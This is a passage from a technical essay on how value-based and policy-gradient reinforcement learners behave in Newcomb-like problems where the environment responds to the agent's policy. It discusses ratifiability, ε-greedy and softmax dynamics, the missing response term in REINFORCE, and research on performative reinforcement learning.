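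The loss can be much larger. In another of the paper's examples, one action always earns 1 more than the other, but 100 × (p − ½)² is subtracted from the reward for either action, where p is the probability that the agent takes the better one. The penalty grows as the agent becomes more predictable. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes the better action and earns −24.

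When the opponent in a symmetric game follows the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by deviating alone. The only ratifiable policy in a twin prisoner's dilemma is therefore to defect. The learning process has a counterpart in fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 and in which each player best-responds to the other's record of past actions. Fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it may not converge. It does converge in two-player zero-sum games and in nearly all two-player games with two actions each. These results don't carry over directly to Newcomblike problems, because a predictor need not respond to the agent's past actions or respond rationally.

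### Learners that stop exploring

If the learner stops trying some actions, its estimates for them can stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues show that any policy it converges to must still be weakly ratifiable, but pure one-boxing meets that condition, so it can persist.

For example, suppose a purely greedy learner (ε = 0) averages its rewards and starts with both estimates at 20, a common way of making a learner try every action once. If it one-boxes first, the predictor sees p = 1 and the agent earns 10. Its estimate for two-boxing is still 20, so it switches, the predictor sees p = 0, and the agent earns 5. It then goes back to one-boxing and never switches again. It also settles on one-boxing if it starts with two-boxing.

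The learner tried each action only once, under a policy that was certain to take it, so its estimates are 10 and 5, the values of the two deterministic policies. If both estimates had started at 0, the learner would have kept taking whichever action it took first, so its one-boxing is due more to the starting values than to the algorithm.

### Policies that never settle

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to stay or flee with equal probability, and an ε-greedy learner never plays it. As ε shrinks, the learner could only converge to always staying or always fleeing. Neither is ratifiable, so it doesn't converge.

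Instead, the agent keeps switching between the cities. While it prefers Damascus, Death is usually there, so the agent's estimate for Damascus falls, while its occasional trips to Aleppo go well. It then switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens. It may well spend equal time in each city, but this doesn't help because Death responds to its current policy, not its long-run record. At ε = 0.1 the agent earns 1.8 on average, whereas it would earn 5 by flipping a fair coin, and its earnings approach zero as ε does.

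Softmax can reach a mixture if the gap between its estimates shrinks along with the temperature. To test this, Bell and colleagues changed the payoffs so that meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. Fleeing to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is then both the optimal policy and the only ratifiable one, and an experimenter can distinguish it from the even mixture that softmax produces at a high temperature. At the 2/3 mixture, both cities are worth about 6.7, while a learner that always chooses Aleppo earns 5. They therefore counted a run as converged if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds.

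The temperature in round n was n to the power −c, so a larger c means faster cooling. There were 20,000 runs at most values of c and 510,000 at each of the finely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner reliably converged when cooling was slow enough. The curve also has a kink at c = 0.5, which appeared consistently and which the paper doesn't treat as an artefact. This is possibly because the noise in an average of n rewards shrinks like n to the power −0.5, so the temperature drops faster than the noise when c is above 0.5, but that is a guess. It is clearer why fast cooling causes problems. If the early rewards for Damascus happen to be slightly low, softmax soon stops choosing it, and the learner never corrects its estimate.

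Softmax can fail to converge even if it cools slowly enough to never stop exploring, as Bell and colleagues showed with the three-action Repellor Problem. Each action's reward is the probability of the next action in the cycle, plus a bonus that applies only when all three probabilities exceed 1/4 and that grows with the action's own probability. The only ratifiable policy is an even three-way mixture, but the bonus makes it unstable. With probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%, the rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01, so the most likely action also has the highest reward. Softmax then shifts towards that action and away from the even mixture. The proof that the policy almost surely never converges requires a few conditions, chiefly that the probabilities become more and more sensitive to differences between the estimated rewards, as they do when a softmax learner cools.

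The formula is contrived and probably won't come up outside the paper. A more natural candidate is loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent draws from the agent's own policy, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. When the agent mostly plays rock, it wins when it occasionally tries paper, so it moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

In five ε-greedy runs with ε = 0.01, the learner kept switching between the actions at increasingly long intervals. This is expected from an estimate that averages the whole past, since a longer history takes longer to overturn. Five softmax runs showed no sign of settling either. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that slowly cooled softmax never converges in this game, and that for ε-greedy even the long-run share of each action fails to converge.

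Failing to converge is an advantage here because the even mixture, the only ratifiable policy, is also the worst policy, earning −3 per round. An ε-greedy learner that always strongly favours some action mostly draws against its copy and, at ε = 0.01, loses only about 0.09 per round.

### How often each action comes up

Even when the policy doesn't converge, the share of rounds in which the learner takes each action might. Bell and colleagues prove three conditions on these shares, for problems with a single state and learners whose exploration fades out. Here, a learner is "committed" to an action while it takes that action with a probability close to 1.

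If the shares converge, every action with a positive share must earn the same when the learner is committed to it. Nearly all the rewards for such an action come from periods of commitment, so its estimate approaches what it earns then, and the learner wouldn't keep returning to an action with a lower estimate than another's.

If several actions have positive shares, then for each of them there must also be another action that earns at least as much while the learner is committed to the first. Otherwise the learner would eventually commit to the first action permanently. Death in Damascus meets both conditions because, when the learner is committed to either city, that city earns 0 and the other earns 10.

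The remaining condition applies to an action that the learner tries infinitely often but whose share of choices falls to zero. Let U be what the main actions earn when the learner is committed to them, and assume that nearly all trials of the rare action happen while the learner is committed to one of the main ones. The rare action must then either earn no more than U during some of those periods, or earn less than U once the learner commits to it.

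In the numerical Newcomb problem, one-boxing earns 10 when the learner is committed to it, and two-boxing earns 5 when the learner is committed to that instead. Because these payoffs differ, the two actions can't both keep a positive share, so if the shares converge, one of them goes to 1. The conditions don't determine which. Two-boxing can take over because one-boxing earns 0 while the learner is committed to two-boxing. One-boxing can also take over, because two-boxing earns 15 when the learner explores it but only 5 after the learner commits to it.

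### An ε-greedy learner in Newcomb's problem

Following the updates by hand shows how one-boxing could take over, though this is an inference from the update rule, not a published result. If a learner has ε = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.25 and the greedy learner's final estimates of 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, it one-boxes in about 99 rounds out of 100. It earns 10 in nearly all of those rounds, so its estimate for one-boxing stays close to 10. The table omits them and shows the next dozen updates to the two-boxing estimate, using the most likely reward each time.

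| Update | Why the agent took both boxes | Reward | New estimate for two-boxing | Action now preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploration | 15 | 7.50 | One-boxing |
| 2 | Exploration | 15 | 9.38 | One-boxing |
| 3 | Exploration | 15 | 10.78 | Two-boxing |
| 4 | Highest estimate | 5 | 9.34 | One-boxing |
| 5 | Exploration | 15 | 10.75 | Two-boxing |
| 6 | Highest estimate | 5 | 9.31 | One-boxing |
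| 7 | Exploration | 15 | 10.74 | Two-boxing |
| 8 | Highest estimate | 5 | 9.30 | One-boxing |
| 9 | Exploration | 15 | 10.73 | Two-boxing |
| 10 | Highest estimate | 5 | 9.29 | One-boxing |
| 11 | Exploration | 15 | 10.72 | Two-boxing |
| 12 | Highest estimate | 5 | 9.29 | One-boxing |

After update 3 the agent prefers two-boxing, so p, its probability of one-boxing, drops from 0.99 to 0.01. The predictor responds by leaving the opaque box empty. The agent two-boxes, earns only 5, and goes back to preferring one-boxing after that single round. About a hundred rounds later it explores by two-boxing again, earns 15, and the cycle repeats. The 15 and the 5 that follows it average 10, which is what one-boxing earns. The policy never converges, but the agent one-boxes about 98% of the time and earns about 9.9 per round.

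If the same learner starts out preferring two-boxing, the predictor receives p = 0.01. Two-boxing then earns about 5, while an exploratory round of one-boxing almost always earns 0, so exploration confirms the preference and the agent keeps two-boxing. As with the replay buffer, the early rounds determine which choice the agent settles on, and here settling on one-boxing earns nearly twice as much. David Krueger and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Q-learning runs on a related problem.

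The one-boxing regime exists only if the agent explores rarely. By the variance formula for data from several policies, one-boxing can match two-boxing only if differences between policies account for at least half of the variation in the agent's actions. Once ε exceeds about 14.6%, an ε-greedy learner can't reach that share however it divides its time between its two policies, so only the two-boxing regime remains.

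It also needs a long memory. At p = 0.99 the opaque box is still empty in one round out of 100. A learner that remembers only the latest reward for each action (η = 1) would then lower its estimate for one-boxing to 0 and switch to two-boxing. To switch back, it would have to explore one-boxing, which happens once in 100 rounds, and find the box full, which happens in one of 100 such attempts. It would spend about 99% of its time two-boxing. With η = 0.25, it takes three empty boxes close together to push the estimate for one-boxing below 5, and with η = 0.05 it takes fourteen. A learner that averages its whole history becomes less and less likely to switch. If its exploration also fades, but slowly enough that it never stops altogether, its share of one-boxing approaches 100%, though its policy never converges.

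### Two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma

Nobody appears to have published a rerun or direct extension of the 2021 Q-learning experiments. Aryal and colleagues reuse several of the test problems, but their agent knows the payoffs and scores whole policies. The closest evidence comes from economists who worry that pricing algorithms might collude without being instructed to.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two ε-greedy Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has two dollars and either keeps them or invests them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, but both do better if both invest. The learners have no memory of past rounds and can't punish each other. They still cooperated most of the time in simulations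 with a large g, with short, irregular bouts of defection.

The mechanism is nearly the same as in the table. While both learners cooperate, a learner that tries defecting gets a high reward, so one eventually switches. The other does badly by cooperating alone and soon switches too. Mutual defection then lowers their estimates of the value of defecting. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change, because they rarely cooperate, and still reflect the time when both cooperated. So both return to cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

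For learners with identical starting estimates, and in the limit of small, frequent updates, they prove that a cooperative regime of this kind exists only below a certain exploration rate. With payoffs in the same proportions as the numerical Newcomb problem (g = 4/3), their formula gives a threshold of 14.6% for the chance of taking the less-favoured action, the same as above. The thresholds match because two learners with identical estimates have identical policies, so each in effect faces a predictor that reads its policy. The match is weaker when the learners start from different estimates. The dynamics are then chaotic, although the simulated learners still cooperate for similar amounts of time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) studies unequal exploration rates, also through simulation.

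The coupling disappears if the learners update both estimates in every round, including the one for the action they didn't take. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners with this extra information always learn the dominant strategy. They use the result to explain earlier pricing simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. In those simulations, firms that learned only from their own prices kept prices high, while firms that also computed what other prices would have earned competed until prices fell. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding learner would look into the opaque box after each round and credit two-boxing with 5 more than one-boxing, whatever it found. It would soon always two-box and earn 5, which is less than it would earn without the extra information.

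In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2021) proves that ε-greedy Q-learners with a constant learning rate end up defecting, which seems to point the other way. The most entrenched form of mutual defection breaks down only if both players experiment in the same round, which happens with probability of order ε², but one player's experiment is enough to start undermining cooperation. As ε shrinks, defection therefore becomes far more durable than cooperation.

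The two results take their limits in different orders. Banchio and Mantegazza hold exploration fixed and make the updates small, whereas Dolgopolov holds the updates fixed, makes exploration rare and allows unlimited time. The order seems to matter in Newcomb's problem too. At η = 0.25, three empty boxes in quick succession can end the one-boxing regime, and three full ones can end the two-boxing regime. But the two-boxing learner opens the opaque box on its own only when it explores, so it has about a hundredth as many chances to switch. Two-boxing should therefore win given unlimited time, but with a small learning rate the wait could easily exceed the length of any real training run.

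Memory of past rounds changes the problem. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) considers a learner that plays against a copy of itself and sees what both did in the previous round. Under certain conditions, it learns the Pavlov strategy, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. This is compatible with the theorem about ratifiable policies, because defecting now causes the copy to defect in the next round.

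### Slowly cooled softmax

The update rule again implies that a softmax learner should end up two-boxing wherever it starts, provided that its temperature falls slowly and each update is small compared with the temperature. Suppose it begins by one-boxing, and exploration gradually raises its estimate for two-boxing until it equals the estimate for one-boxing. An ε-greedy learner would then jump from p = 0.99 to p = 0.01, but the softmax learner passes through p = 0.5, where it tries both actions often and finds that one-boxing earns 5 and two-boxing earns 10. These are accurate estimates of the causal values, and they move the policy further toward two-boxing.

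At any fixed temperature β, the learner can settle only where its estimate for two-boxing is 5 higher than its estimate for one-boxing, so it one-boxes with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(5/β)). This is 38% at β = 10, 27% at β = 5 and under 1% at β = 1, and the average reward falls from 6.9 to 6.3 to about 5. If the temperature falls too fast, the learner may stop exploring while one-boxing still has the higher estimate, and keep one-boxing like the greedy learner.

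### How far "Q-learning is causal" holds

The slogan fits the slowly cooled softmax learner well. It also holds for any value-based learner whose policy converges while it keeps exploring, as long as the predictor reads the policy and not the action. But it poorly predicts what an ε-greedy learner with a small, fixed exploration rate will do over a realistic number of rounds, because that learner may take both boxes 2% or 99% of the time.

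The one-boxing learner isn't an evidential decision theorist either. It doesn't estimate the value of its policy, and it one-boxes because it switches between two policies and its estimate for two-boxing keeps mixing rewards from both. In Death in Damascus, the same kind of switching leads it to the city where Death is waiting.

Bell and colleagues would rather extend value-based learning to detect and correct these failures than abandon it, because most real environments respond mainly to actions and only partly to policies, and the algorithms are well developed. They also mention the alternative of learning the expected reward as a function of the whole policy. This would avoid the problem in principle, but in 2021 they considered it an open question whether it was practical.

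## Why policy gradients leave out part of the effect

A policy-gradient learner changes its policy directly instead of choosing by Q-values, but in a policy-dependent environment it may still fail to find the policy with the highest average reward. The standard update accounts for how a change of policy alters the agent's actions, but not for how it alters the predictor's response. In the numerical Newcomb problem, the learner therefore moves towards two-boxing, and its average reward falls as it learns.

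### The standard update

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, in 1992. Its policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and gives action a the probability π(a). In a one-step problem with fixed rewards R(a), the average reward is

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

where the sum runs over the actions. Only π(a) depends on θ, so the gradient of J, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

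∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

The agent can't compute this sum without knowing the reward for every action. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), so the sum is the average of R(a) ∇log π(a) over the actions the agent takes. The agent can take one action, receive a reward r and change θ by η r ∇log π(a), where η is the learning rate. Over many rounds these steps average out to the true gradient, so the agent doesn't need a model of its environment.

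### The response term

If the reward also depends on the policy, both factors in the sum change with θ, and the product rule gives

∇J = Σ R(a, π) ∇π(a) + Σ π(a) ∇R(a, π)

The left sum, the action term, is the effect of taking some actions more often while the predictor's response stays the same. The right sum, the response term, is the effect of the change in the predictor's response while the mix of actions stays the same. REINFORCE estimates only the action term, because sampled rewards come from the current policy and don't show how the reward for each action would change if the policy were slightly different.

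To see the two terms in the numerical Newcomb problem, let p be the agent's probability of one-boxing and q the predictor's forecast of it. The average reward is then

10q + 5 − 5p

The expected reward has a slope of −5 when only p rises, because the agent gives up the transparent box more often, and a slope of +10 when only q rises. Since the predictor sets q equal to p, the true slope is +5, but REINFORCE follows the slope of −5.

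A common way to write a policy with two actions is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where p is the probability of one-boxing. The average update to θ is then −5p(1 − p) times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, a learner that starts at p = 0.9 needs about 53 average updates to reach p = 0.1, and its average reward falls from 9.5 to 5.5 on the way. A learner that starts at p = 0.99 needs about 190 updates to reach 0.9, because it rarely takes both boxes and so gets few samples of the higher reward for doing so. At p = 1 the average update would be zero, so the policy would never change.

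The ε-greedy Q-learner could keep one-boxing for a long time because its estimates mixed rewards from different policies. REINFORCE uses each reward once, under the policy that produced it, so no such mixture can keep it one-boxing.

Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as its recent average or, in language-model training, the average for a group of answers. This reduces noise but doesn't make the learner respond to a general fall in rewards. The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. If the rewards for all actions fall below the baseline by the same amount, each update lowers the probability of whichever action was taken, and these changes cancel on average.

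Other policy-gradient algorithms compare a proposed policy with the current one on data that the current one collected. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove a formula that splits the difference in value between two policies into the new policy's advantage in the old environment, the change in rewards and the change in transitions. The comparison on old data omits the last two terms. When p moves from 0.5 to 0.4, the advantage in the old environment is +0.5 and the change in rewards is −1, so the policy value falls from 7.5 to 7. An algorithm that measured only the advantage in the old environment would count every step down to p = 0 as an improvement.

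### Reinforcing the predictor's draw

REINFORCE can recover the response term if the predictor forecasts by running the policy. Suppose the predictor samples an action from the policy before the agent acts, and fills the opaque box if that action is one-boxing. The average payoffs are the same as before, because the sampled action is one-boxing with probability p. But each round now contains two samples from the policy, and training could use the final reward to reinforce both.

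At p = 0.5 the four possible rounds are equally likely. The table shows each round's contribution to the slope for p, which is the product of the round's probability, its reward, and the sum of ∇log π for the draws that training reinforces.

| Predictor's draw | Agent's draw | Reward | Contribution if training reinforces only the agent's draw | Contribution if it reinforces both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
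| One box | One box | 10 | +5 | +10 |
| One box | Two boxes | 15 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Two boxes | One box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | 5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Total | | | −5 | +5 |

The predictor's draw adds exactly the missing +10, and at any other p it also adds exactly the missing amount. The learner needs no information about how the predictor works. If the predictor takes several draws, the update still recovers the response term as long as training reinforces all of them.

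That condition is easy to miss. If the predictor runs a frozen copy of the policy, or the training code records only what the agent did in front of the boxes, the slope goes back to −5.

Which reward each draw receives also matters. Suppose two copies of a policy each choose between keeping 5 and giving the other copy 10. This twin prisoner's dilemma gives each player the same payoffs as the numerical Newcomb problem. If training reinforces each copy's move with that copy's own payoff, it pushes both towards keeping the 5, even though it reinforces every draw. To recover the response term, training would also have to reinforce each move with the payoff it produced for the other copy.

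### A causal reasoner who may be in the simulation

Neal uses much the same idea to argue for one-boxing against a very accurate predictor, since the agent may be the predictor's simulation without knowing it. In the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to one-box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work through this for the original amounts in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, the expected value of one-boxing is $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000).

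In the numerical version, the same sum is ½ × 10 − ½ × 5 = 2.5. This is half the slope of +5 from the table, because the causal reasoner averages over the two draws while the gradient adds them.

With a less reliable predictor, the answer depends on how the agent assigns probabilities to being real or simulated. Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate because it simulates the agent 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The agent could count the expected number of draws, 1 real and 0.6 simulated, and conclude that it is the simulation with probability 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. Philosophers call this thirding, after a similar puzzle about a sleeper who doesn't know how often she has been awake. Alternatively, the agent could use halfing, which splits the 60% chance that there is a simulation evenly between being simulated and being real, and gives a 30% probability of being the simulation.

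A thirder calculates that one-boxing is better by 0.375 × 10 − 0.625 × 5, or about 0.6. A halfer calculates that it is worse by 0.5. The policy value has a slope of 0.6 × 10 − 5 = +1, so the thirder is right about which policy earns more. Training that reinforces every draw always favors the thirder's choice, because each kind of draw affects the update in proportion to how often it occurs.

### One policy called several times

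Game theorists studied the same structure earlier, in games of imperfect recall, where a player faces several decisions and can't tell them apart. The standard example is Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. The driver can reach two identical exits and can't remember at either whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit earns 4c(1 − c) + c² on average, which is highest at c = 2/3.

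A causal reasoner who counts draws accepts this policy. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the probability of being at the first exit is 3/5. At the first exit, continuing is worth 2 more than leaving, and at the second it is worth 3 less. The average difference is 3/5 × 2 − 2/5 × 3 = 0, so neither action is better.

A memoryless policy-gradient learner can solve this problem with standard REINFORCE. Both decisions occur within its episode, so the update has a term for each, weighted by the final reward, and the two terms sum to the true gradient. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's draw usually happens outside the episode, so the update has no term for it.

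As Cooper and colleagues recount, Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the best policy in such games always passes the causal test with thirding. Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that a policy passes exactly when no small change to it raises the policy value to first order. Cooper and colleagues extend both results to predictors and other agents that are not exact copies of the agent but whose behaviour depends smoothly on its policy.

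In the paper's main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if, for each decision, she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority choice with probability 5/6. Dorothea's choice would then be simulated six times across both decisions and made once for real, so she should think she is in a simulation with probability 6/7.

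Three of Dorothea's policies pass the causal test: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. They earn about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. The 36% policy is the worst of all and the 88% policy is the best. A learner that followed the full gradient from a starting point below 36% would therefore end up never cooperating. Including the response term ensures that the learner follows the gradient of its actual payoff, but it can still settle at a local maximum.

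Three simulations are enough here because the formula is a suitable polynomial. In another version, the formula contains a square root, so no finite number of simulated draws can reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues therefore match only the slope of the response near the current policy. They also give a rule that needs no simulations, in which the agent's credence in being some part of the environment depends on how strongly that part responds to the policy. If the response is differentiable, every optimal policy passes both tests.

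The approach fails when the response is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which causal decision theory rejects the only optimal policy, whatever reasonable beliefs the agent has about which copy it is. Beliefs are reasonable here if they give some credence to being each exact copy that might exist and none to situations that can't arise. The results also require separate decisions to be independent draws once the policies are fixed.

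Gradient learners also have trouble when the predictor's response is discontinuous. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever p is at least 0.5. The best policy is p = 0.5, which earns 12.5. At any other p, a small change doesn't affect the forecast, so the response term is zero and even the full gradient is −5. A learner that starts at p = 0.9 therefore keeps lowering p. Its payoff rises from 10.5 to 12.5 at p = 0.5, drops to about 2.5 just below that, and then rises to 5 at p = 0.

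Cooper and colleagues suggest that when a predictor calculates p without running the agent, the agent might still identify with the prediction, because it will match the agent's behaviour. Even if that is right for a reasoning agent, it doesn't change REINFORCE's update, which depends on which draws the training code reinforces and not on what the agent believes about itself.

### Performative reinforcement learning

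Other researchers study policy-dependent environments under the name performative reinforcement learning, after performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets each policy π produce its own Markov decision process M(π), with its own rewards and transitions. A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in M(π). It is performatively optimal if it has the highest policy value when each policy is evaluated in the environment it would produce.

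Stability is almost the same as ratifiability. The main difference is that a ratifiable policy, unlike a stable one, must choose well even in states it never visits. Mandal and colleagues say that Bell and colleagues' earlier model doesn't lead to a notion of equilibrium because its environment depends non-deterministically on the policy. This seems mistaken, since the model's rewards and transitions are functions of the policy and ratifiability is an equilibrium concept.

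In the numerical Newcomb problem, always two-boxing is stable but earns 5, compared with 10 for the optimal policy of always one-boxing. The gap is much smaller in an example by Mandal and colleagues. An agent takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The rewards are ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, with ε below ¼. Always taking b is stable and earns ½ per step. Setting θ to ¼ makes b more valuable and earns ½ + ε/8 per step.

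Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining. An engineer deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, finds the best policy for the environment as it now is, and deploys that one. If the process settles, the final policy is stable, meaning that it is the best one for the environment it produces. In Newcomb's problem, whatever p the engineer deploys first, two-boxing earns 5 more in the data. The next policy therefore always two-boxes, and further retraining doesn't change it.

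Retraining can also cycle between policies without settling, so the convergence proof needs further assumptions. It assumes that small changes in behaviour have limited effects on rewards and transitions, and it adds a penalty on concentrated behaviour, with a weight λ large enough to keep each new policy close to the last. In the numerical Newcomb problem, treated as a single step with no later rewards, the theorem requires λ to exceed 240. At that weight the penalty dominates, and the process settles at p ≈ 0.49 with a reward of about 7.4. The reward is higher because the penalty pushes the agent towards p = 0.5, not because retraining takes the value of a reputation into account. The condition is also far stricter than necessary here, since retraining would settle at any λ.

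Mandal and colleagues prove that taking one gradient step per deployment, instead of fully retraining, also leads to the stable policy. The step uses the rewards in the current environment and doesn't account for how the new policy would change them, so it leaves out the response term just as REINFORCE does. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends retraining to problems with very many states and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies. The bound is reassuring if the environment responds only weakly to the policy, but in Newcomb's problem the response is strong.

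### Algorithms that aim for the optimal policy

Basu and colleagues propose an algorithm, PePG, that adds the response term to the gradient. In problems with several steps, this term has one part for how the policy changes the rewards and another for how it changes the transitions. In the numerical Newcomb problem, the engineer would have to specify that raising p by 0.01 raises the reward for either action by 0.1. PePG would then add 10 to REINFORCE's gradient of −5, and the total of +5 would move the policy towards one-boxing.

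If we treat filling the opaque box as a transition to a state called "full" with probability p, the part of the update for transitions reinforces that transition with the reward that follows, just as it would reinforce a draw by the predictor.

The formula printed in the paper multiplies the gradient of the log transition probability by the advantage of the current state and action. Taken literally, this omits the effect: the advantage doesn't depend on the next state, and the probabilities of all next states sum to 1, so the product averages to zero. The algorithm uses the return the agent actually received, which does depend on the next state, so its estimate can include the effect.

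The guarantees in *Performative Policy Gradient* (ICML 2026) are weaker than its abstract suggests. The paper claims convergence to performatively optimal policies, but its theorems assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the policy, and they leave an error that more training does not remove. In the paper's more specific model, in which rewards are linear in the policy's parameters, this error is Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest possible reward. Since rewards may lie anywhere between −Rmax and Rmax, the error is half the largest possible gap in value between two policies. Basu and colleagues note, however, that the error in their more general theorem vanishes if the environment stops responding to the policy over time.

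The experiment by Basu and colleagues is more encouraging. In 1,000-iteration runs on a small grid world, averaged over 20 random seeds, PePG reached a return of about 18, and a version with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomising, reached about 11. Two retraining methods started near 0 and made little or no progress. They were designed to find stable policies, so their lower returns aren't surprising. Basu and colleagues say the grid world is the only benchmark available for the field.

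PePG needs the derivatives of the environment's response, which an engineer will rarely know. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with an algorithm that deploys two versions of the current policy, changed slightly in opposite directions, and lets the environment respond to each. The difference between their returns, divided by the distance between the two policies, gives the slope in that direction. In Newcomb's problem, deploying p + 0.01 and p − 0.01 gives average rewards that differ by 0.1, and dividing by 0.02 gives the correct slope of +5. Evolution strategies also estimate slopes this way.

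The algorithm estimates the gradient by averaging over many random directions, then moves part of the way towards the policy that the estimate favours. It keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, because the entropy bonus in its objective makes the gradient grow without limit as a probability approaches zero. The proof again assumes that the response is smooth, and also that the agent visits every state often enough. If the entropy bonus is strong enough compared with the response, the algorithm reaches a policy as close to optimal as the engineer wants, but otherwise some error may remain.

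The optimal policy here maximises reward plus the entropy bonus, so it still randomises. With a bonus weight of 5, the optimal policy in the numerical Newcomb problem one-boxes 73% of the time and earns about 8.7. The stable policy for the same objective one-boxes 27% of the time and earns about 6.3, as the softmax Q-learner did at a temperature of 5.

Without a model, the method needs many deployments. The number grows roughly with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. This may be acceptable in a simulator, where Chen and Huang report that their algorithm did better than retraining. With a fleet of cars, each evaluation would have to last until other drivers had adjusted to a barely different driving style.

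### Stability when the response is not smooth

All of these convergence proofs assume that the environment changes gradually with the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops that assumption by letting the engineer deploy a mixture of policies. At the start of each episode, a random draw selects one policy from the mixture, and the environment responds to that policy.

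A mixture is globally stable if no single alternative policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produces. Mixing can help even when no single policy is ratifiable, as in the earlier version of Death in Damascus, where Death always goes to the city the man is more likely to choose. Suppose the man draws between a policy that picks Damascus with probability 0.51 and one that picks it with probability 0.49. He earns 4.9 on average, while any fixed alternative would earn 5 in the environments these two policies produce. He can make this difference as small as he likes by moving both probabilities closer to 0.5.

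Local stability is a weaker condition. It weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, so a bad choice in a rarely visited state counts for little, even if a better policy would go there often. Mandal proves that a single policy is locally stable exactly when no direction of change improves it while the environment stays fixed. The action term then offers no further improvement, so ordinary policy gradients tend to settle at locally stable policies.

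Mandal shows that a simple algorithm reaches local stability however the environment responds to the policy, even if the response is discontinuous. In each state, the algorithm gives more weight to actions with higher accumulated value, and it needs only the trajectories from its own deployments. Global stability is harder to reach. In one constructed problem, a locally stable solution exists, but every mixture of policies is at least a fixed distance from global stability. A variant of the algorithm comes close to global stability if transitions can't vary much with the policy, and reaches it if only the rewards respond.

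In Newcomb's problem, only the rewards respond to the policy and there is only one state, so local and global stability coincide. The algorithm repeatedly computes that two-boxing is worth 5 more, so it ends up two-boxing. The result therefore strengthens the case that learning leads to the causal recommendation, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants the reward of 10 for one-boxing.

### Do policy gradients already optimise commitments?

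The predictor and the training code determine whether policy-gradient methods choose as if the agent had committed to its whole policy before the predictor made its prediction. Informal writing on decision theory sometimes claims that they already do. In each case below, the average reward per round has a slope of +5 in p.

| How the forecast arises | Slope that REINFORCE follows |
|---|---|
| The predictor reads the random seed and knows the action | +5 |
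| The predictor draws from the policy once, and training reinforces that draw | +5 |
| The predictor draws from the policy once, and training ignores that draw | −5 |
| The predictor reads the probability p | −5 |
| The predictor expects the agent to repeat its previous action, and training credits later rewards | 10γ − 5 |

In the top row, the reward is fixed at 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so there is no response term to leave out. The claim therefore holds for the simplest seed-reading predictor. In the bottom row, it holds approximately when γ is close to 1.

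Reading the seed is not always enough. Suppose the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. Let p be the probability that it would. A full box then always leads to one-boxing and a reward of 10. An agent that sees an empty box takes both and earns 5, so the policy value is still 5 + 5p. But the box is empty because the agent would have taken both boxes if it had been full, and REINFORCE can't adjust the probability of that choice because the agent never actually made it.

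The baseline now matters too, because the predictor knows the seed, so what the agent sees is tied to what it is about to do. Without a baseline, REINFORCE follows a slope of +10. Many algorithms subtract the average reward for the current state. When the box is full, the agent always gets 10, so the average is also 10. The slope is then 0, and p stays at its initial value.

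## Learners that score whole policies

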